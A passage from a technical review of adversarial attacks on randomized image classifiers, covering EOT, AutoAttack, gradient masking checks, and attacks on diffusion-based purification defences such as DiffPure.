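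Sitawarin and colleagues isolated this error with a version of BaRT that used only differentiable transformations. A 40-step EOT attack left accuracy at 65.28% with the imitation networks and 26.06% with exact gradients. Ignoring the transformations in the gradient calculation left accuracy at 41.25%, so using the imitation networks made the attack weaker than ignoring the transformations did.

Averaging over more draws can't correct this kind of error, because the error is systematic. The tuned defence in the previous comparison used only differentiable transformations, so imitation networks don't explain why EOT failed or why the new attack succeeded.

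### Why AutoAttack struggles with random networks

Researchers often use AutoAttack as a standard test, and one of its four attacks uses no gradients. However, AutoAttack can stop too soon against a random network because it saves time by ending most searches at the first misclassification. This is sensible for an ordinary network, but a random one may have misclassified the image only because of an unlucky draw.

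To allow for this, Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an Imagenette image as fooled if the network misclassified it even once during the whole AutoAttack run. Accuracy was still 77.34%, higher than under plain EOT with the stricter count. AutoAttack's mode for random networks, which uses 20 draws per step, did worse than the standard mode and left 88.62% accuracy when they retested the finished images.

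AutoAttack works against some random networks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested random choice among several networks and found AutoAttack very effective. When the networks had been trained only on unaltered images, even PGD without EOT found changes that fooled all of them, which the paper attributes to their shared architecture. A more diverse set of networks could defeat that PGD attack but not AutoAttack. An attack's success seems to depend on how similar the random draws are and whether an image that fools one draw tends to fool the next.

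### Smoothing a jagged loss

Averaging over draws gives a better estimate of the gradient at one image but no information about the loss a short distance away. If the loss is jagged, even an exact gradient may point up a tiny spike. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) therefore add small Gaussian perturbations to the image and average the gradients at these nearby points. Against a random network, they combine this with EOT by taking several draws at each point.

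They tested four defences that add noise inside the network. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack without EOT or smoothing left one defence, parametric noise injection, with 50.6% accuracy. Adding EOT with 16 draws lowered this to 49.1%, smoothing over 16 points lowered it to 48.7%, and using both lowered it to 34.8%. Another defence, which adds noise only just before the final layer, had 46.6% accuracy against the attack without either method, 39.5% with EOT, 39.7% with smoothing and 21.3% with both.

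The combined attack computed 256 gradients per step, while each method alone computed 16, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. EOT with 256 draws would have been a fairer comparison. A fifth defence, which isn't random, provides better evidence. In a 100-step attack, smoothing lowered its accuracy from 43.6% to 25.9%, so a jagged loss can obstruct an attack even without gradient noise.

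Both problems appear in a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the defence's loss around an image and found large spikes. Freezing the randomness removed most of the spikes, and averaging over random draws partly smoothed the surface.

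They then strengthened the attack in stages. These are the accuracies at a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

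Using the more effective of this attack and a second one on each image gave final accuracies of 10.9% and 13.6%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the adversarial examples. Adding EOT lowered accuracy by only about five points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The last stage used up to 100 draws, but it also changed the loss and the number of steps, so the figures don't isolate the full effect of averaging. In a separate test of their second attack, Zhang and colleagues found that using enough draws was crucial, but using more than 100 didn't consistently improve the results.

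### When computation or queries are limited

Even when an attacker can average away the noise, doing so takes much more computation. Sitawarin and colleagues needed a thousand or more steps, which at ten draws per step comes to 10,000 or more gradients for each image. That is roughly a thousand times as many as a good attack on an ordinary network uses.

Athalye and colleagues would not count this as robustness. They argue that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That makes sense when the attacker has the network and can run it as often as they like. If the original calculation is quick, doing a thousand times as much computation may still be practical, particularly if the attacker needs to alter only one image.

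Defenders also face the extra computation. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training, needs an attack that is strong but takes little computation. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random networks with a 50-step version of their attack. On Imagenette, accuracy under attack rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%, which they attribute to the attack being too weak with so few steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 41.30%, but two ordinary networks with adversarial training scored higher, at 45.30% and 46.89%.

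Noise is a more serious obstacle when the attacker can only send images to an online service and read the scores it returns. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, study such attacks. Without access to the network, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and seeing how the scores change:

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}.$$

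Here $f$ is the lead of the top class over the next, $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the size of the trial change. If each returned value of $f$ has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise in the estimate has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s/\mu$. Halving $\mu$ therefore doubles the noise and quadruples the number of queries needed to average it down to the same level.

Suppose a trial change truly lowers the lead by 0.001 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. A single comparison then wrongly shows the lead rising about 47% of the time. To reduce this to 16%, the attacker must repeat the comparison about 200 times, which takes 400 queries for one direction. An attacker with the network's weights gets the derivatives for every pixel value from one gradient computation.

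Some attacks skip the gradient and try random changes, keeping those that lower the lead. Noise makes them accept bad changes and reject good ones. A service that charges for queries or limits their number could make either kind of attack impractical, even though it would succeed with unlimited queries. Gao and colleagues also accept that random transformations make attacks harder for someone with few queries. But they add that the attacker may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing them.

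Javeri and colleagues consider random outputs an inadequate defence, because an attacker can average the responses or make more queries. They propose changing the returned probabilities in a fixed way, so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the true one. Repeating a query then doesn't help, because the error is the same each time. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a stronger conflict between the two gradients weakens the guarantee that an attack converges. They also report lower success rates for four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

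The defence alters the network's output probabilities but never changes the top label. The network therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as before, and the defence only makes them harder to find. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the true gradient and ignore the altered probabilities.

### How to interpret a failed EOT attack

Developers of random defences often run EOT to show that their results do not depend on gradient masking. Wang and colleagues did so for random switching in 2019 and saw no significant gain from more than ten draws per step.

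Ten draws can be too few against other defences. In the tests of *DRIFT*, accuracy fell by about 19 points at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255 when the number of draws per step rose from 5 to 20.

Even if accuracy stops falling as the number of draws increases, a better attack may exist. On the Imagenette defence, the usual EOT attack left accuracy at about 75% with 5, 10 or 20 draws, but a different loss and optimiser lowered it to 6.34%. A plateau is good evidence that extra draws no longer help that particular attack, but the attack may still be limited by a poor loss, a jagged loss surface or an incorrect gradient.

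*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker alters the image to fool the averaged network, but a single random draw of the network classifies it. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a particular altered image is harmless.

Researchers can also overstate an attack's success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that when a defender averages many draws, a tester should average over enough draws before calling an altered image adversarial. Coding mistakes can inflate the results too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation mistakenly applied the perturbation limit separately to each stage of a multi-stage attack, so the total change could be ten times too large. For the corrected version, they saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

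One way to test an attack is to run it where adversarial examples certainly exist. Zhang and colleagues did this by keeping most of the defended network but retraining its final layer so that every test image has a differently classified image nearby. The original attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" passed this test only 60% of the time. Its failures on the real defence were therefore weak evidence of robustness, since it also missed many adversarial examples that were known to exist.

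## If the attack fails, are there fewer adversarial examples?

An attack on a random network can fail because the network has few adversarial examples or because the attack is bad at finding them. To tell these apart, we need a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### A definition without gradients

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, start from the chance that a random network gets an image wrong. Write $F(x,\theta)$ for the label that the network gives to image $x$ on draw $\theta$. If the correct label is $y$, the attacker wants the allowed change $\delta$ that makes a mistake most likely:

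$$q(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \Pr_\theta\left[F(x+\delta,\theta)\ne y\right].$$

The network is robust at $x$ if $q(x)$ is small, meaning that no allowed change makes a mistake likely. The average of $q(x)$ over all images is the adversarial risk, the error rate under the best possible attack.

Neither the gradient nor its variance appears in this formula. The maximum covers every allowed change, including changes nobody knows how to find, so a real attack can only give a lower bound on $q(x)$. Noisy gradients may make that bound less accurate, but they do not change $q(x)$.

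The formula describes a defender who predicts from one draw. Däubener and Fischer instead define the prediction as the class with the highest average output over all draws. This prediction is not random, so whether an altered image fools the network does not depend on any particular draw.

Pinot and colleagues also split the adversarial risk into the errors the network makes without an attack and the extra errors the attack causes. Looking only at the extra errors can be misleading. A network that picks labels uniformly at random is useless, but it has no extra errors because no change to the image can make it worse. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* adds that randomness cannot improve on the best fixed classifier when there is no attacker, so any benefit must come from reducing the extra errors.

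Estimating how often the model misclassifies even one altered image takes many draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that judging each image on a single draw gave very unstable results, even when the attack had averaged 20 draws per step. Its remedy is to save the altered images and classify them again on 50 fresh draws. Re-testing images from an earlier attack in this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported, probably because some of the original successes were lucky draws.

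### Large gradient noise with almost no protection

An invented example shows how little gradient noise need have to do with robustness. Take an ordinary classifier and add the following term to one of its logits, the scores that it computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$a\,\sin(b\,u\cdot x + \varphi).$$

Here $u$ is a fixed unit vector in image space, and the network samples the angle $\varphi$ uniformly at random on every run. Let $a = 0.01$ and $b = 10{,}000$.

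A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the logit moves by at most 0.01. The sine term's slope along $u$ is $ab\cos(b\,u\cdot x+\varphi)$, which ranges from −100 to 100. Over the random angle $\varphi$, this slope has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71. If the logit's original gradient has length 1, an attacker who averages gradients over random draws needs about 5,000 draws per step to reduce the noise to the size of that gradient.

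This enormous gradient variance provides almost no protection. An altered image that puts a wrong class ahead by more than 0.01 still fools the model on every draw. The randomness can change the outcome only for images within 0.01 of a tie. Doubling $b$ would double the gradient noise and quadruple the number of draws needed, but the range of affected images would stay the same.

An attacker who knows about the extra term can also leave it out and use the original classifier's gradient, which requires no averaging. Dhillon and Carlini's final attack on activation pruning similarly ignored the pruning when computing gradients.

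Adversarial training can make a deterministic network more robust even though its gradient variance is zero, so a network does not need gradient noise to be robust.

### Robustness that comes from making more mistakes

Real defences change a network's predictions as well as its gradients. Gao and colleagues study the effect on predictions in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each "image" is a single number $x$ drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The two classes are equally common. Without a defence, the best classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x$. The attacker can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

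The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean is not zero because random transformations usually shift images away from the ones the network trained on. If the classifier keeps using the sign, it makes many more mistakes, since the −1 class now lies on the boundary. Retraining fixes this by moving the boundary from 0 to 1. The defender can then remove the remaining noise by voting over many draws, which restores the original classifier exactly.

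With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack, all points | Correct under attack, among points correct before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, boundary retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

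Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, noise helps, but the benefit shrinks as the defender restores the classifier's accuracy. When every point is counted, noise makes the classifier worse, and restoring accuracy only brings it back to its original performance.

Gradient noise cannot explain the rise from 82% to 86%, because the attacker in this model always knows which way to push. The rise occurs because the measure leaves out points that are misclassified even without an attack. Adding noise puts half of the −1 class on the wrong side of the boundary, so those points no longer count. The +1 class is now further from the boundary, so 93% of its correct points stay correct under attack. Out of every 100 points, the attack now causes about 10 extra errors instead of 15, but the errors without an attack rise from 16 to 29.

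Gao and colleagues turn this pattern into a theorem about a trade-off between robustness and invariance. Invariance is the probability that the defended classifier gives the same label as the undefended one. The theorem states that as the defender increases invariance to recover accuracy, robust accuracy among the initially correct points strictly decreases. According to Gao and colleagues, the proof makes four assumptions:

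- The defence only adds a random number to the input.
- The defender increases invariance by moving the boundary.
- Voting comes after retraining and uses many draws.
- The added noise has mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker's limit is also 1.

When the attacker's limit is 1, exactly half of all points survive the attack at every stage, whatever the boundary or the amount of noise. Robust accuracy falls during the repairs only because more points are correct before the attack. In this setting the defence never saves any points, so the theorem doesn't show that it saves some and later loses them. This supports Gao and colleagues' view that the apparent robustness is a by-product of errors.

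They found a similar pattern in real networks. On Imagenette, they tested BaRT with up to six random transformations, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. With strong Gaussian noise in place of the transformations, attacks aimed at a particular label almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

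The Imagenette attacks used one draw per step, so they don't fully separate changes in predictions from changes in gradients. Gao and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on noisy images also makes gradients smoother, so the same attack could succeed more often even if the network had no more adversarial examples than before.

A test on CIFAR-10 reduces this problem by averaging 20 draws per step. The attack again aimed for a particular label:

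| Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the two networks that resisted every attack were barely better than guessing. If a network hardly responds to the image, an attacker can do little to change the network's output by altering it.

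After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded less often at higher noise levels, which the one-dimensional model doesn't predict. In that model, voting restores the original classifier. A real network has a curved boundary, so a vote over noisy copies of an image produces a different classifier, which may be more robust than the original. Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomised smoothing, which can certify the robustness of individual predictions.

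*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a later article by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, suggests that a defence could instead choose randomly among separate ways of solving the task, each accurate on its own, with adversarial examples that don't transfer between them. That could avoid the trade-off, because the network would not need to make mistakes on ordinary images. But this is hard to achieve, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack largely defeated three networks trained with this aim.

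### What happens when the randomness is frozen?

If randomness protects a network, removing it should make the network easier to attack. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on three CIFAR-10 defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Before every prediction, they reset the seed (the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers), so each defence used the same draws every time.

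For randomised smoothing, the frozen and random versions had the same accuracy under PGD once each vote used about five noisy copies of the image. The published defence uses 100 copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining several nearby predictions.

They found the same for an energy-based defence, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it repeatedly to look more like the training data. Freezing the initial noise made almost no difference at any of the four perturbation sizes they compared.

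The third defence adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one frozen noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the protection comes from the noise removal, which is deterministic in their version. (Later work on diffusion defences, including *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a much larger drop.)

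Gradient noise does not easily explain the result with two patterns. Adding the second pattern raised accuracy by 16 points, even though an attacker can compute both gradients at every step and average them exactly. More likely, many altered images fooled the model under one pattern but not the other, or PGD was poor at attacking both together.

If freezing makes no difference, gradient noise didn't stop the attack, but something other than real robustness may have. In the sine example, freezing the angle removes all the randomness, but the slope along $u$ still changes sign about every 0.0003 units. A PGD step of 0.005 jumps over many of these reversals, so the attack would do almost as badly on the frozen network. The network would seem robust even without randomness, although nearly all its adversarial examples would still be there.

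A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because freezing tells the attacker which draw will classify the image. The attacker can then choose a different change for each draw, whereas a random network forces them to choose one in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}\{F(x+\delta,\theta)\ne y\}\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\delta}\,\Pr_\theta\left[F(x+\delta,\theta)\ne y\right].$$

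The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the network makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. The left side is the error rate for an attacker who knows the draw, and the right side is $q(x)$. Suppose there are two equally likely draws, and some allowed change fools the network under each draw, but no single change works for both. The best attack then always succeeds if the attacker knows the draw, but only half the time otherwise. This difference is real protection as long as the next draw stays secret. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* treats all of it as gradient masking, which is justified only if a robust network must withstand an attacker who knows the draw.

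### An attacker who keeps trying

How small $q(x)$ needs to be depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the network makes a mistake, and call this weakness the "nag factor". If each prediction is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance that $N$ predictions are all correct is $p^N$. When $p$ is 90%, the chance that ten predictions are all correct is about 35%. To keep the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts below 10%, the network's chance of error on each attempt can be only about 1%.

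A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image achieves nothing. Lucas and colleagues compared the random and frozen versions of randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, with no adversarial changes to the images. They grouped these predictions into votes and calculated how often at least one vote would be wrong over repeated attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the frozen one at every vote size they tried, including the published setting of 100 copies.

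The fall from 90% to 35% assumes that every image has the same 90% chance of being classified correctly. An average of 90% could also mean that the network always gets the same nine images in ten right and the tenth wrong, in which case repeated attempts would gain nothing. If half the images are always right and the other half are right 80% of the time, the average is still 90%, but 55% of images are classified correctly on all ten attempts. Predicting accuracy under repeated attempts therefore requires knowing the chance of a mistake for each image.

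The comparison also favours the frozen network because it assumes the attacker can only resubmit the same image. An attacker who can change the image between attempts might find a frozen network easier to attack, since its outputs contain no noise. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against attackers who must search by sending queries, but they recommend avoiding it when the attacker has the network's weights.

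### Checks for gradient masking, and what they miss

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, including attacking the defence with its randomness frozen at a single draw. If that attack fails, they advise looking for a fault in the attack before crediting the defence. Once the attack works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. They warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

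A transfer attack avoids the defended network's gradients by making adversarial examples on a similar network, then submitting them to the defended one. If they work better than a direct attack, the defended network's gradients are probably misleading. For a random defence, a natural substitute is the same network with the randomness switched off. This would expose the sine defence immediately, and it did expose activation pruning. A failed transfer attack is much less informative, because the substitute may be too different from the defended network.

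Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. An attacker who also has gradients should do better, so Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as strong evidence of masking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) applies this check to a random defence on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 76.63% under AutoAttack's mode for random networks. According to the paper, lower accuracy under AutoAttack is the expected result when gradients are informative.

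But randomness also disrupts gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that random networks were the most common kind of network to defeat them. The gradient-based attack could therefore find slightly more adversarial examples than the gradient-free one while both miss most of them. One solution is to hold the random draw fixed while running the gradient-free attack, so that its measurements contain no noise.

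*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* also reports that accuracy kept falling as PGD ran for longer, up to 100 steps, and presents this as reassuring. It is better seen as a reason to run the attack for even longer, because by Carlini and colleagues' test, an attack has run long enough when doubling the number of steps no longer improves it.

Another check is to increase the perturbation limit. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, argues that a larger limit gives the attack more room without changing the masking. If the attack then succeeds, the robustness at smaller limits is more likely to be real. However, an attack with noisy gradients still makes some progress, so it might succeed at the larger limit while missing most of the adversarial examples at the smaller one. In the earlier random-walk calculation, 100 single-draw steps moved a pixel value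 about 35% of the way to its limit. Tripling both the limit and the step size would move it about as far as a perfect attack could under the original limit.

Large limits are better for catching a broken attack. If every pixel value can change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that still fails at that limit is broken. *Keep It Real* also uses a simple control that replaces the gradient with random noise. For one compression method, the attack worked about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient provided almost no useful information.

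Testers can also search without gradients by trying many random changes to each image. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand on each of about a hundred images. If a random change fools the network on an image where the main attack failed, the main attack needs improving. But random changes often miss adversarial examples that a good attack would find, so a failed random search is only weak evidence that there are none.

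Lucas and colleagues propose a more systematic search for networks with frozen randomness. It tests a regular grid of points on a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image. They then run PGD within the same slice. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found adversarial examples for 92% of the images for which any of their methods found one. On a network with discontinuous activations, it found them for only 63%, while the grid search found them for 95%, so PGD was missing adversarial examples that existed. But a six-dimensional slice is a tiny part of a space with 3,072 dimensions, so an image may still have adversarial examples elsewhere even if the search finds none.

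Most of these checks compare one attack with another, but the attacks can all miss the same adversarial examples. A tester can instead plant adversarial examples in a modified copy of the network, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the attack finds them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of this kind and reports that it could have revealed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 published defences that later attacks broke. An attack that fails the test is probably too weak to measure robustness, but one that passes may still miss adversarial examples in the real network, where nobody knows in advance which images have them.

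## Does randomness protect diffusion-based purification and noisy hardware?

Diffusion-based purification tries to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The cleaning relies on a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. Most later studies attack DiffPure, a version that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It works as follows:

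1. DiffPure mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, $a$ is about 0.9.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in about 100 small steps. Each step subtracts some of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. The classifier labels the cleaned image.

The noise in the first step has a standard deviation of about 16% of the brightness range, five times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. It should mask the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then restores a normal picture. But *NADD* (2026) points out that too much noise can make the model rebuild the image as another class. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy peaked at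 about twice the usual number of noising steps.

Purification also rarely undoes the attacker's change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small perturbations and found that they mostly smooth or redirect the perturbations instead of restoring the original response.

### Why the gradients are noisy and expensive

Cleaning one CIFAR-10 image uses about 300,000 random numbers, and the input gradient depends on all of them. To compute this gradient, an attacker must differentiate through the classifier and all 100 denoising steps. Each step runs a large network, and ordinary differentiation keeps every run's intermediate results in memory. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

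An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 such gradients per image. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an attack of this size on 1,024 ImageNet images. It took about seven days on eight GPUs, or more than an hour of GPU time per image.

Researchers have used several ways to save memory:

- BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds this reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, but not for diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images.
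- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, so its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker differentiates through those.
- Checkpointing saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed. It gives the exact gradient if the code is correct.

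As with BaRT's imitation networks, averaging over more draws does not remove the errors from a poor approximation.

### An attacker who knows the draw

Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's robustness to noise washing out the perturbation. Liu and colleagues argue that it comes mainly from the attacker not knowing which random numbers the defence will use. They tested this by telling the attacker some or all of those numbers.

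Their version of DiffPure used a smaller diffusion model. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255, averaging ten draws per step when the attacker did not know the draw. Without purification, the classifier got every attacked image wrong. With purification, the results were:

| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
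| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

The full 30-point drop is larger than the 21-point drop Lucas and colleagues found when they froze the noise in a similar defence. Cleaning that works without secret randomness can account for at most 17 points of robust accuracy.

Gradient noise may not account for all 30 points, though, because an attacker who knows the draw can also tailor the change to it.

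Another test by Liu and colleagues helps separate these effects. The attacker received 128 complete noise patterns and averaged the gradients over all of them, so the mean had no sampling error. A single step along this mean raised the loss much less than a step tailored to one known pattern. Sampling error can't explain that difference, so the gradients for different patterns must point in different directions. However, the test measured only the loss after one step, not how many images the model would misclassify under a full attack on all 128 patterns.

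Liu and colleagues recommend making the gradients even more variable. They argue that this makes the mean gradient harder to estimate and moves it further from the best direction for any particular draw. It does make the mean harder to estimate, but moving the mean further from each draw's best direction helps the defender only if the added variability also shortens the mean gradient.

To test the idea, they added an extra noisy correction to the denoising. Robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. The attack used ten draws per step in both cases, so a more thorough attack might erase the gain.

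Other results in the same paper suggest that the amount of randomness matters less than the choice of diffusion model. A version with no fresh noise during denoising had 42.19% robust accuracy, compared with 47.27% for the fully random one. With a newer diffusion model called EDM, the figures were 60.45% and 62.50%. Switching to EDM therefore made a much bigger difference than removing all the noise after the first step. (EDM's settings for the amount of noise also differed, so the model itself may not account for the whole improvement.)

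### How much came from gradients, draws and counting?

DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim were among the first to challenge this figure. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a new attack and a stricter way of counting successes. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reported coding errors in several earlier attacks, including DiffHammer, and ran corrected versions.

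The table shows how many percentage points of DiffPure's accuracy each change removed on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

| Study | Better gradients | More draws per step | Stricter counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 27.5 | not separated | no change |
| Liu and colleagues | not separated | 13.1 (from 1 to 10 draws) | no change |
| *DiffHammer* | 18.0 | 1.4 (from 10 to 20 draws) | 19.9 |
| *DiffBreak* | 32.8 | not separated | 22.3 |

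These figures come from different attacks and classifiers, so they can't be added across rows. But the gradient calculation made a large difference in every study that isolated it.

Lee and Kim strengthened PGD with EOT by using better gradients. The attack left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint method and 46.84% with a surrogate process. The surrogate also has fewer noisy steps, so a steadier gradient may have contributed. Consistent with this, adding denoising steps to the surrogate at twice the usual noise level sometimes weakened the attack, even though it brought the surrogate closer to the real defence.

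In DiffHammer's tests, BPDA left 70.74% of predictions correct, while PGD with gradients taken through the purifier left 52.73%. Kassis and colleagues later found that those gradients were also wrong. The code computed the cleaned image with small denoising steps but calculated the gradient as if the steps had been larger.

Even a rounding error can make the gradient badly wrong. Checkpointing has to repeat the denoising at exactly the same time points, but a common software library stores those times in a slightly different form. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues found that this mismatch produced an error as large as the gradient at DiffPure's usual settings. After they corrected this and other faults, their attack reduced accuracy to 39.45% when the defender took a majority vote over ten cleaned copies, compared with 72.27% for BPDA under the same rule.

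MimicDiffusion, a related defence, generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy but did not compute a meaningful gradient through this guidance. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy was 25.78%, even though the defender now took a vote over 128 copies.

One comparison in DiffBreak overstates the effect of the gradient correction. For predictions from a single purification, Kassis and colleagues report a drop in robust accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%. The higher figure comes from the unmodified AutoAttack, which counts a single wrong answer as success. Liu and colleagues had already fixed this and lowered the figure to 56.25%, so a fairer estimate of the improvement is about eight percentage points.

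In Liu and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96% when the attack used ten draws per step instead of one. The attack took only 20 steps, and four steps in the same direction were enough to reach the perturbation limit, so it had little opportunity to average noise across steps. Ten draws also took ten times the computation. A single-draw attack with more and shorter steps might have closed some of the gap.

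*DiffHammer* tested a longer attack that also kept a running average of past gradients. Doubling its draws from 10 to 20 lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points. Kassis and colleagues measured how much repeated gradient estimates for one image varied, and found that the variation kept falling noticeably until about 64 draws. Ten draws therefore still left some gradient noise, but reducing it further barely helped DiffHammer's attack.

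**Choosing which draws to follow.** Wang, Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to a "gradient dilemma". They assume that some draws share a weakness while others need different changes to the image, so following the average gradient can fail on both groups, as it did with Dbouk and Shanbhag's pairs of networks. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which draws share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It lowered average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD.

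They also tried two attacks designed to reduce gradient variance. One left 50.55% accuracy, making it slightly stronger than PGD, and the other left 59.12%, making it weaker. This would be surprising if gradient noise were the main obstacle, but all these attacks may have used the same faulty gradient code.

Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected gradients and a majority vote. On DiffPure, DiffHammer's method now beat the standard attack by only three images out of 256. On GDMP, another diffusion defence, it did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy while the standard attack left 16.8%. The draws may still disagree, but an attacker with correct gradients doesn't seem to need a special method to handle the disagreement.

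*DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* both report worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as safe only if the network classifies all ten purified copies correctly. This models an attacker who can submit the same image ten times. Under DiffHammer's attack, accuracy was 42.54% averaged over draws but 22.66% by the worst-case rule. Even with no attack, this rule lowered accuracy from 90.98% to 76.56%, because purification sometimes causes the network to misclassify a clean image.

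In DiffBreak's tests, worst-case accuracy fell to 17.19%, compared with 39.45% for the majority vote. But the attack ran for up to 100 steps, checked ten purified copies after each step, and stopped at the first mistake, so an image had up to 1,000 chances to fail. Even if the network misclassified only one draw in 1,000, the image would have a 63% chance of counting as broken over the full 1,000 draws. Retesting the finished images on ten fresh draws would show how many of these successes were luck.

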